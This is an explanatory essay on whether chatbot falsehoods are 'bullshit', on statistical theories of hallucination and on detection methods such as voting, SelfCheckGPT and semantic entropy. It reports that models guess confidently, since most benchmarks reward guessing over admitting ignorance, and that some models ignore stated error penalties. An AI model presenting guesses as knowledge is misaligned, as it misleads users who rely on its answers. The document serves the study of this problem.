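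Wyatt and others read Frankfurt as describing a way of asserting things, so a system that can't assert can't bullshit in his full sense. Yet *Chatbot apologies* (2025) finds that the charge of bullshit fits well with the view that chatbots make no genuine assertions. Frankfurt's comparison of bullshit with counterfeits suggests how the two fit together. A forged banknote isn't money, and it does damage because people take it for money. Even if there is no forger, a chatbot's answer might be a forged assertion in the same way.

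The comparison works only for text that people take as a report. *Chatbot apologies* points out that indifference to truth is the wrong complaint when a chatbot writes that it is sorry for the confusion, because nobody expects an apology to track truth the way an assertion does. To call the apology bullshit, we would have to stretch the term to cover indifference to whether it succeeds as an apology.

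### Judging the answer instead of the speaker

All these disputes arise because Frankfurt and the Glasgow researchers give process-based accounts of bullshit. An output-based account defines bullshit by a fault in the statement itself, not by how the statement was produced, so it doesn't need a theory of machine minds.

*Deeper into Bullshit*, by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, notes that the Oxford English Dictionary gives the noun two senses. Frankfurt had analysed something close to one of them, insincere talk. The other is nonsense or rubbish, which an honest person can produce. A true statement can't be bullshit in this second sense, though it can in Frankfurt's. Cohen focused mainly on academic writing and on "unclarifiable unclarity", his term for obscure writing that can't be made clear without becoming unrecognisable as what the writer said. One test is to add the word "not"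 to a sentence. If it seems exactly as plausible as before, the reader hasn't grasped any claim in it. Cohen allowed for other faults too, such as grossly bad arguments and hopelessly speculative remarks, like the claim that everyone spends much more time thinking about sex than people did a hundred years ago.

According to Prospect, Frankfurt replied that Cohen had declined to define "clear" and so couldn't say how much unclarity makes a text bullshit. A text may also seem obscure at first because it is original. The bigger difficulty in applying Cohen's account to chatbots is that their factual errors are seldom unclear. "The bridge opened in 1932" is clear even when it is false, and adding "not" reverses its meaning.

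*What's Wrong with Bullshit* (Cova, 2024) defines bullshit more broadly, to include claims that track the truth. For example, a diner orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. Whoever wrote the menu took care to match the name to the dish, but the name is still bullshit. A CV is also bullshit if it describes two months of typing survey results into a spreadsheet as responsibility for "data management, integration and integrity". If these examples are right, a model's output can be bullshit even when the model tracks the truth.

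Cova concludes that a claim is bullshit if it seems to make an interesting contribution to some inquiry, but a minimally competent inquirer who looked closer would find its contribution much less interesting. This inquirer understands the terms, can spot an obvious fallacy and knows what most people know. Looking closer means asking what the claim really means and checking easily available information. Cova sets the bar this low so that a bold hypothesis doesn't count as bullshit if a colleague needs years of work to disprove it.

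In another of Cova's examples, a man called John trusts documentaries and repeats what they say. His remark is bullshit if he repeats that homeopathy can cure cancer, but not if a different documentary leads him to say that homeopathy doesn't work, although he takes the same care in both cases. On a process-based account, where John's carelessness is what makes a remark bullshit, both remarks would count as bullshit, and so would most of what anyone says.

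Wyatt simplifies this for language models. An assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. If someone asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a theory of truth and none of the five it lists exists, the list is bullshit. If Claude reviews a draft paper as a tough referee would and finds real flaws that the writer had missed, the review isn't bullshit. The Glasgow account classes both as bullshit, and Gunkel and Coghlan count this against it. Wyatt admits that a better process-based account might also distinguish the two. Fisher's could, if the system had checked one answer and not the other.

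The simpler definition has drawbacks. It drops Cova's minimally competent inquirer, so a careful scientist's mistake can count as bullshit if it helps nobody. It also doesn't clearly fit the sardine example. Wyatt says that the grand name does nothing for a diner deciding what to order, but the name does at least reveal that the dish is seafood, which would matter to someone with an allergy. Finally, it defines only bullshit assertions, so if Almotahari is right, it applies to no chatbot until someone replaces "assertion" with something like "sentence that a user takes as an answer".

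### Three answers about one bridge

Suppose a model without a search tool gives three users different answers about when Aldermoor Mill Bridge opened. The right year is 1911.

| Answer | Hicks and colleagues (process-based) | Cova (output-based) | Wyatt (output-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1911." | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
| "It opened in 1932." | Bullshit | Bullshit if a quick check would expose it | Bullshit |
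| "It opened at a time of great change for the area." | Bullshit | Bullshit | Bullshit |

The Glasgow account classifies all three answers the same way because the same process produced them. On the output-based accounts, the correct date is not bullshit, even though the model was guessing, but the vague answer is, because it sounds informative yet would fit almost any bridge and is too vague ever to be shown wrong. An answer like "early in the twentieth century" is also imprecise, but it would help someone who only wanted to know whether the bridge was Victorian.

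Cova and Wyatt can disagree about whether the answer 1932 is bullshit. If a plaque on the bridge gives the date and a photograph of it is online, a minute's search would reveal the error, and both would call the answer bullshit. If the only record is a line in an old county newsletter, the minimally competent inquirer would find nothing to support either date. Cova's definition then gives no obvious reason to call 1932 bullshit but not 1911. Under Wyatt's definition, 1932 is still bullshit because it is wrong and the user wanted the year.

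Neither kind of verdict gives a user much help in deciding whether to believe a date. The Glasgow verdict is available in advance but is the same for every answer. Wyatt's verdict separates the right date from the wrong one, but only a user who already knows the right date can apply it. Cohen recommended criticising the product rather than the process, because only the product is visible. That works for obscure philosophy and for the vague answer, where the fault is visible in the text, but not for "1932", because it looks just like "1911".

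Wyatt's account of bullshitting as an activity is more useful here. Something is bullshitting when it uses a process that produces bullshit more often than not. In the invented example, the model had a 95% chance of naming a wrong year, so it was bullshitting about the bridge even when it happened to give the right one, 1911. Someone can measure this error rate by checking a sample of answers about minor bridges, and a user can then apply the result to an unchecked answer.

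How often a language model produces bullshit depends on the question and on how developers trained the model. Wyatt imagines asking two models when Sally Hemings, a woman whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born. Developers trained the first only on medical articles from 2000 to 2025 and trained it to answer every question, so it is disposed to produce bullshit. The second avoids this because its training data include a great deal of early American history and it answers only when it has information on the subject. The difference in when the models answer would be enough, because a model trained only on medical articles could also avoid bullshit about Hemings if its developers had trained it to respond "I don't know" when it lacked information.

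## The view that false answers are statistical errors which tests reward

Any chatbot could answer a question about Sally Hemings or Aldermoor Mill Bridge with "I don't know", since the phrase is common in its training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) try to explain why chatbots so often guess instead, without appealing to what a machine cares about or intends. They argue that learning to predict text produces false statements even if the text contains none, and that these survive further training because most tests of language models reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. A revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps the argument and adds experiments.

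One of their examples is Adam Kalai's own birthday. They told DeepSeek-V3 to give the date only if it knew it. On three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the right season.

### From writing statements to judging them

Base models almost never misspell a word, yet they often get birthdays wrong. To explain the difference, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with the simpler task of classifying a finished statement as valid or not. Computer scientists have studied errors in yes-or-no tasks like this for decades. If a model that would be bad at judging statements must also be bad at writing them, what they know about the causes of classification errors also applies to errors in writing.

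The proof divides the plausible texts a model might produce into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. For hallucinations, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood. The proof assumes that the training text has no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E.

The judging task takes half of its test items from the training distribution and half at random from E. A language model can do this task if we compare the probability it gives each text with 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. Texts above that threshold count as valid and the rest count as errors. The share of test items that this procedure gets wrong is err_iiv, short for the error rate on "Is-It-Valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

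err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability of the same texts in the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from analysing the two mistakes a judge can make. If the judge accepts a false text, that text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model gives it a probability of more than 1/|E|. The model therefore writes these accepted falsehoods at least twice as often as they appear on the test.

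The judge can also reject valid texts. Suppose the valid texts below the threshold make up 30% of the training distribution, and therefore 15% of the test items. The model must give everything below the threshold a total probability within δ of 30%. Very little of that can go to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives the inequality.

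A birthday example shows how tight the inequality can be. Suppose a model has no information about when someone was born and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. Since the right date makes up half of the test, err_iiv is 1/2. Nothing is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and by the inequality the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The true error rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%. If the model had learnt the date and gave it all the probability, the judge would make no mistakes and the inequality would set no minimum error rate.

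δ measures miscalibration at a single threshold. Training tends to keep it small, for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues gave for the calibration of base models. A model can avoid errors by having a large δ. One that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of answers and declines everything else. Both would predict ordinary text very badly, so Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models.

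Their account also explains why some errors are common and others rare. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from its photograph. Other errors occur because the model is badly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Language models process tokens such as "EEP" rather than individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got the count right by spelling the word out.

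### Facts that appear only once

The inequality doesn't determine how big err_iiv will be. For facts that follow no pattern, an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), estimated the error using Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Given a large sample of facts, the chance that the next one will be new is roughly the share of the sample that occurs exactly once. We can see why by removing one item at random and treating it as the next draw. It is new to the remaining sample exactly when it occurred only once in the full sample.

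Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People post many sentences like this, and nobody can tell from the others whether a new one is true. A calibrated model must give unfamiliar sentences of this kind, taken together, about as much probability as they have in real text. Far more of them are false than true, so nearly all of that probability goes to false ones. If half of such posts occur only once in the training data, about half of the ones the model generates will be hallucinations.

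The 2025 paper extended the result to models that answer questions and can abstain. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, sr (the "singleton rate") is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The formula gives a lower figure, 18% before subtracting δ with a hundred million training examples and less than 8% with a million. They also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum in this setting.

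The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose the training data mention twenty people's birthdays once each and four celebrities' birthdays twenty times each. The singleton rate is 20 mentions out of 100, or 20%, even though twenty of the twenty-four people appear only once. The predicted error rate assumes that users ask about celebrities as often as the training text mentions them. People who ask mainly about obscure subjects should expect more errors.

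The theorem also doesn't imply that a model will get the once-mentioned facts wrong. It could memorise every date it had seen and make all its errors on people it had never read about. The once-mentioned facts help to estimate how many such people there are. So the theorem can't by itself explain a wrong year for Aldermoor Mill Bridge, because the newsletter gave the right one. That error is more like the invented book and article references that chatbots became notorious for. Most publications appear many times in training data, on CVs, web pages and library lists. Kalai and Vempala therefore found no statistical reason for models to invent references, and suggested that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles.

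At the other extreme, every country's capital appears many times in the training data, so the singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

### What the theorems leave out

The inequality holds for any probability distribution over texts, so it formally applies to chatbots as well as base models. But it gives a useful lower bound only if δ is small, and further training can make δ large. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Kalai and Vempala interpret this loss of calibration as a trade-off for reducing hallucination. It also means that we can't use the theorems to determine how often a finished assistant must be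 wrong.

Reasoning also weakens the link, because it disrupts calibration. Search matters because the singleton bound limits what a model can learn from its training examples, and the pages a search tool fetches are extra evidence. Kalai and Vempala treat their result as a reason to have models consult a database of facts, even one compiled from the same training data.

The framework fits open-ended writing poorly. It counts a biography with twenty false dates as one error, the same as a biography with one. Long answers that make few checkable claims are even harder to score. The framework also leaves out how much an error matters and what a user meant by an ambiguous question.

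*Innovation* (2026) identifies a deeper limitation of the 2023 framework, which has no notion of truth beyond the training distribution. A "fact" is any statement that distribution can produce. A true statement missing from Wikipedia would therefore count as a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. The 2025 paper separates valid texts from errors in advance but still assumes error-free training data. Neither framework covers a misprinted date that fifty websites have copied. Kalai and colleagues expect such mistakes to raise real error rates above their lower bound.

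### Why most tests reward a guess

The theorems don't explain why assistants still hallucinate after further training, so Kalai and colleagues look at how developers test them. Most tests, or benchmarks, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to a model with a search tool whenever the search finds nothing useful.

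This incentive works through developers, who compare training data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. A change that makes a model more willing to admit ignorance can therefore seem to make it worse. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which the suggested score is 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

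OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini slightly higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

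The example also shows that leaderboards don't force developers to prefer guessing, since OpenAI released the more cautious model even though its accuracy on this test was slightly lower. Kalai and colleagues did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, a comparison that would have shown how much hallucination the usual rule causes. They proved that this rule rewards guessing, but not that it is the main reason assistants guess. RLHF may also contribute, but its effect on truthfulness is a separate question.

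### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on a confidence threshold t. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for an answer with probability p of being right is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a confidence of 0.3 should abstain, since answering would earn 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average. At a confidence of 0.8 it should answer, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects it.)

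| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at confidence 0.3 | At 0.8 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6 | −1 | +0.5 |

Exams have long used penalties like these, including India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, as exam instructions do, so that a single model can do well under small and large penalties by adjusting how often it abstains. If the penalty is unstated, a model that guesses more will win when it is small and one that abstains more will win when it is large, and developers can argue endlessly about which penalty is fair. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalties in the main benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests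 rarely appear on leaderboards.

The *Nature* version tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without a safeguard, in which it wrote two answers and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. The safeguard reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy in all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also raised the other models' scores.

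Most of this improvement didn't depend on telling the models about the penalty. When graders deducted a point for each error without saying so in the question, the safeguard still raised every model's score. Stating the rule mattered more when there was no penalty, because the models could then follow an instruction to always guess. But in that case the researchers also changed the safeguard, so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The experiment shows that the proposed scoring would stop penalizing a useful safeguard, but not that models trained under such scoring would hallucinate less.

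### Objections to the account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that explaining false answers by incentives misunderstands how language models work. A guess implies an alternative, such as withholding an answer, and a language model has no mechanism for withholding one because it must always produce the next token. On this view, incentives change the style of the output, but the model must still produce some.

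The premise is true, but "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, which a model can produce like any other. GPT-5-thinking-mini did so on about half of the SimpleQA questions. The objection would still have some force if models abstained at random or only in response to certain wordings. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested what predicts abstention in GPT-4o. The model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to its answers, had about ten times the effect of alternatives such as the difficulty of the question. GPT-4o abstained less when it was more confident, even without being given a confidence threshold.

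A different objection is that hallucination can never be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The proof does not contradict the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions and declines the rest, because the two sides define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the correct one, so declining a question that has an answer would count. Kalai and colleagues count only false statements. Their definition is more useful to a person deciding whether to believe an answer, but it can make an unhelpful model look good.

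Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to follow such thresholds in tests and still guess in ordinary conversation, where it has to estimate on its own how serious an error would be.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The four models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the safeguard, so declining every question would have scored higher. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) suggests that poor self-knowledge isn't the main problem. As the penalty rose, the confidence that models stated remained stable and ranked their answers about as well as before, so they could have used it to decide when to abstain, but they mostly didn't.

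*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated models' willingness to abstain from their attention to the threshold. The study tested twelve versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the option to abstain and ignoring the penalty for errors. Without the instruction, a higher threshold made them abstain slightly less.

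Moon also told the models how likely an answer was to be right, so that they didn't have to estimate this themselves, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they scored 0.037. These models are much smaller than the ones in the *Nature* study, so the result may not apply to those. It still shows that a high abstention rate in a benchmark is poor evidence that a model is weighing the stated risk.

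One remedy is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each model estimate whether its own answer was correct, adjusted the estimate using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the adjusted estimate exceeded the threshold. This filter clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 0.5. But when Moon made the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to another, the filter did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 0.75. A filter like this may need new questions with known answers whenever the subject changes.

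Training can also help, but early attempts failed. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a detail of the method. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose one of four answers is right and three are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the right answer gets a training signal of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With a penalty of 9, the signals are the same, because the division cancels the larger penalty. The size of the penalty affects the signals only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

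He and colleagues dropped the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to stop the largest penalties from dominating training, without changing the best decision. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. So one model can learn to respond to different thresholds, although its accuracy at the highest threshold was still below the 90% requested.

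### Current tests and scores

At least one prominent scoreboard now penalises errors. The company Artificial Analysis ranks models with an index that combines several benchmarks. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of the index dropped MMLU-Pro, one of the tests that Kalai and colleagues had criticised for giving no credit for abstaining, and added AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes this test as a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it and refusals leave it unchanged, so zero means as many right answers as wrong ones. This amounts to a threshold of 0.5, which is a real change but still rewards a guess with a 51% chance of being right. Anthropic reported a similar "net score" for Claude Opus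 4.6.

Scores on this test have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. In later results from Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. On the current version of the test, 1.1, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest accuracy, at 79%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

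A model can have a low hallucination rate without having much knowledge. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, and in the earlier results another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest, at 1%. OpenAI pointed out in 2025 that recognizing its limits can be easier for a small model. A model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to estimate how reliable its answer would be. A model that declines almost everything will also rarely hallucinate, so the rate means little without the accuracy beside it.

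Developers' own figures need similar care. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the page that announced GPT-6 Astra in September. The first copy gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, and one saved about three hours later gave it as 2%. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance. Both versions showed the new model hallucinating much less than the old one, but the correction more than halved Astra's reported rate without changing how often the model would mislead a user.

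## The view that consistent answers are more likely to be true

Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a model writes two answers to each question and abstains if they conflict. The safeguard assumes that a model should repeat an answer it has learned but vary its answers when it is guessing. Someone who can't check an answer can therefore get some evidence of whether it is true by asking again.

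*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the idea with next-token probabilities. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put a high probability on "footballer", because Messi appears so often in its training text. After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many occupations, so repeated samples name different ones. In the invented example of Aldermoor Mill Bridge, the probability is similarly spread over many years, and ten samples would typically name eight or nine different ones.

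Agreement can help a user choose an answer and decide whether to trust it, and it can succeed at one task while failing at the other. In a very large sample about the bridge, the most common answer would be 1932, which is wrong. But 1932 would get only 12% of the votes, which is a good reason not to trust it.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are calibrated when confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers, which supports the view for short answers. Chatbots have had further training, which weakens calibration, so the view needs separate evidence for them.

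### Taking a vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned the idea into a method for problems with short final answers:

1. Show the model a few worked problems, so that it writes out its reasoning.
2. Draw many solutions to the new problem (40 in their experiments), at a temperature high enough to vary the reasoning.
3. Keep only the final answer from each solution.
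4. Return the most common one.

In one of their examples, Henry goes on a 60-mile bike trip, stops after 20 miles and stops again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far apart the stops are. When Google's PaLM model always took the most likely next token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions calculated the distance in different ways and both got the right answer, 25.

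Wang and colleagues hypothesized that different correct methods lead to the same answer, whereas mistakes tend to lead to different ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave that solution didn't improve on this. Accuracy was 74.1% when the researchers adjusted the probabilities for the solution's length and 59.9% when they didn't. Variety in the reasoning mattered. With LaMDA, another Google model, voting over 40 sampled solutions raised accuracy on the same problems from 17.1% to 27.7%, while voting over 40 reorderings of the worked examples, with no random sampling, raised it only to 19.2%. Answers that more of the solutions agreed on were also right more often.

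The vote counts only final answers. One sampled solution correctly concluded that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but used slightly wrong population figures.

Voting can work even if the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and whose wrong answers vary. Suppose there are seven possible wrong answers, each with a 10% chance. In 40 samples, the right answer gets about 12 votes and each wrong one about 4, so the right answer usually wins. But if one wrong answer has a 40% chance, it gets about 16 votes, and drawing more samples makes it more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made small models less accurate on most of the hard science problems it tested.

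Stronger models make fewer errors for voting to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models, using a second model to pick the most consistent answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, taking 20 samples instead of one raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 0.4 percentage points, or one question out of 250, at about 20 times the cost. On the mathematics test MATH-500, 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98% to 99.6%. Loo considers such gains hard to justify at the price. But the gain on MATH-500 removes four-fifths of the errors, which could be worth paying for when a mistake has serious consequences.

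Voting matters more on harder problems. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 questions from recent mathematics competitions. The majority vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time, so in the other 57% of these cases no method of choosing among the samples could have found it.

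Ma and Zhang then drew eight more answers from the same model and replaced the vote's answer if at least five of them agreed on a different one. This rarely changed the result. When the vote was wrong, usually no five of the new answers agreed. This supports the view, because it means the models' answers tended to scatter on problems they couldn't solve. But answers may scatter less as models reason more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that switching on a model's reasoning mode made its wrong answers match more often.

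### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

Voting needs a short answer that software can count. Two biographies of the same person won't match word for word, so Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT to check one sentence at a time. In the version that worked best, the software generates 20 more passages from the same prompt and asks a language model whether each one supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If a model's description of Aldermoor Mill Bridge mentions a timber crossing weakened by floods, and only one of the 20 other descriptions supports this, the sentence scores 0.95, which marks it as a probable hallucination.

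To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences to be at least partly inaccurate. The researchers then measured what share of the sentences flagged by each method were inaccurate, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Flagging sentences at random would score 73%. The best method based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 87.5%, and SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4%.

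When the task was to pick out the accurate sentences, SelfCheckGPT scored 67%, compared with 27% for picking at random. Averaged over the same range of settings, about a third of the sentences it picked were still inaccurate, partly because so few sentences were accurate to begin with.

When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation between the detector's scores for whole passages and the human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The samples were a good substitute for a source, but not as good as the source itself. They also required a lot of computation, because checking a typical passage of eight sentences against 20 samples takes 160 comparisons.

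### Semantic entropy

Short answers can also differ in wording without disagreeing, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring how widely the answers spread over different meanings, a quantity they called semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the method further in *Nature*. It has three steps:

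1. Draw several answers to the question. The *Nature* experiments mostly used ten.
2. Group the answers by mutual entailment. One answer entails another if the other must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question, and a language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

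Here p(c) is the probability of the group with meaning c, and the sum runs over all the groups. If the model's developer doesn't reveal token probabilities, p(c) can be the share of samples in the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performed about as well.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with a question about the capital of France. A model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two merge into one group with probability 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

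Suppose that further training has made a model much more likely to say that Aldermoor Mill Bridge opened in 1932. Of ten samples, seven now give 1932, two give 1928 and one gives the right year, 1911. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten samples gave 1932, the entropy would be −1 × ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value, although every answer would be wrong.

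| How ten samples split | Share of the most common answer | Semantic entropy (nats) | Fewest answers that must be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0.69 | 5 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 | 3 |
| All different | 10% | 2.30 | 9 |

Entropy doesn't always rank questions in the same order as the majority share, so lower entropy doesn't always mean a better-supported answer. An even split between two answers has lower entropy than a 7–2–1 split because it involves only two meanings, but the most common answer has a 50% share in the even split and 70% in the 7–2–1 split.

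Farquhar and colleagues try to detect only one kind of hallucination, which they call "confabulations". These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. They set aside errors that a model repeats consistently, such as a misconception learned from its training text.

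Each detector's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.687. The test counted all wrong answers, including consistent ones that semantic entropy can't catch, so it probably understates how well the method detects confabulations. Even so, at 0.79, a right answer looked more suspect than a wrong one about a fifth of the time.

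Some of the false alarms come from how the method groups answers. When the researchers asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some of its answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The method groups two answers together only if each entails the other, and the year doesn't entail the full date, so it put them in different groups and treated the model as uncertain.

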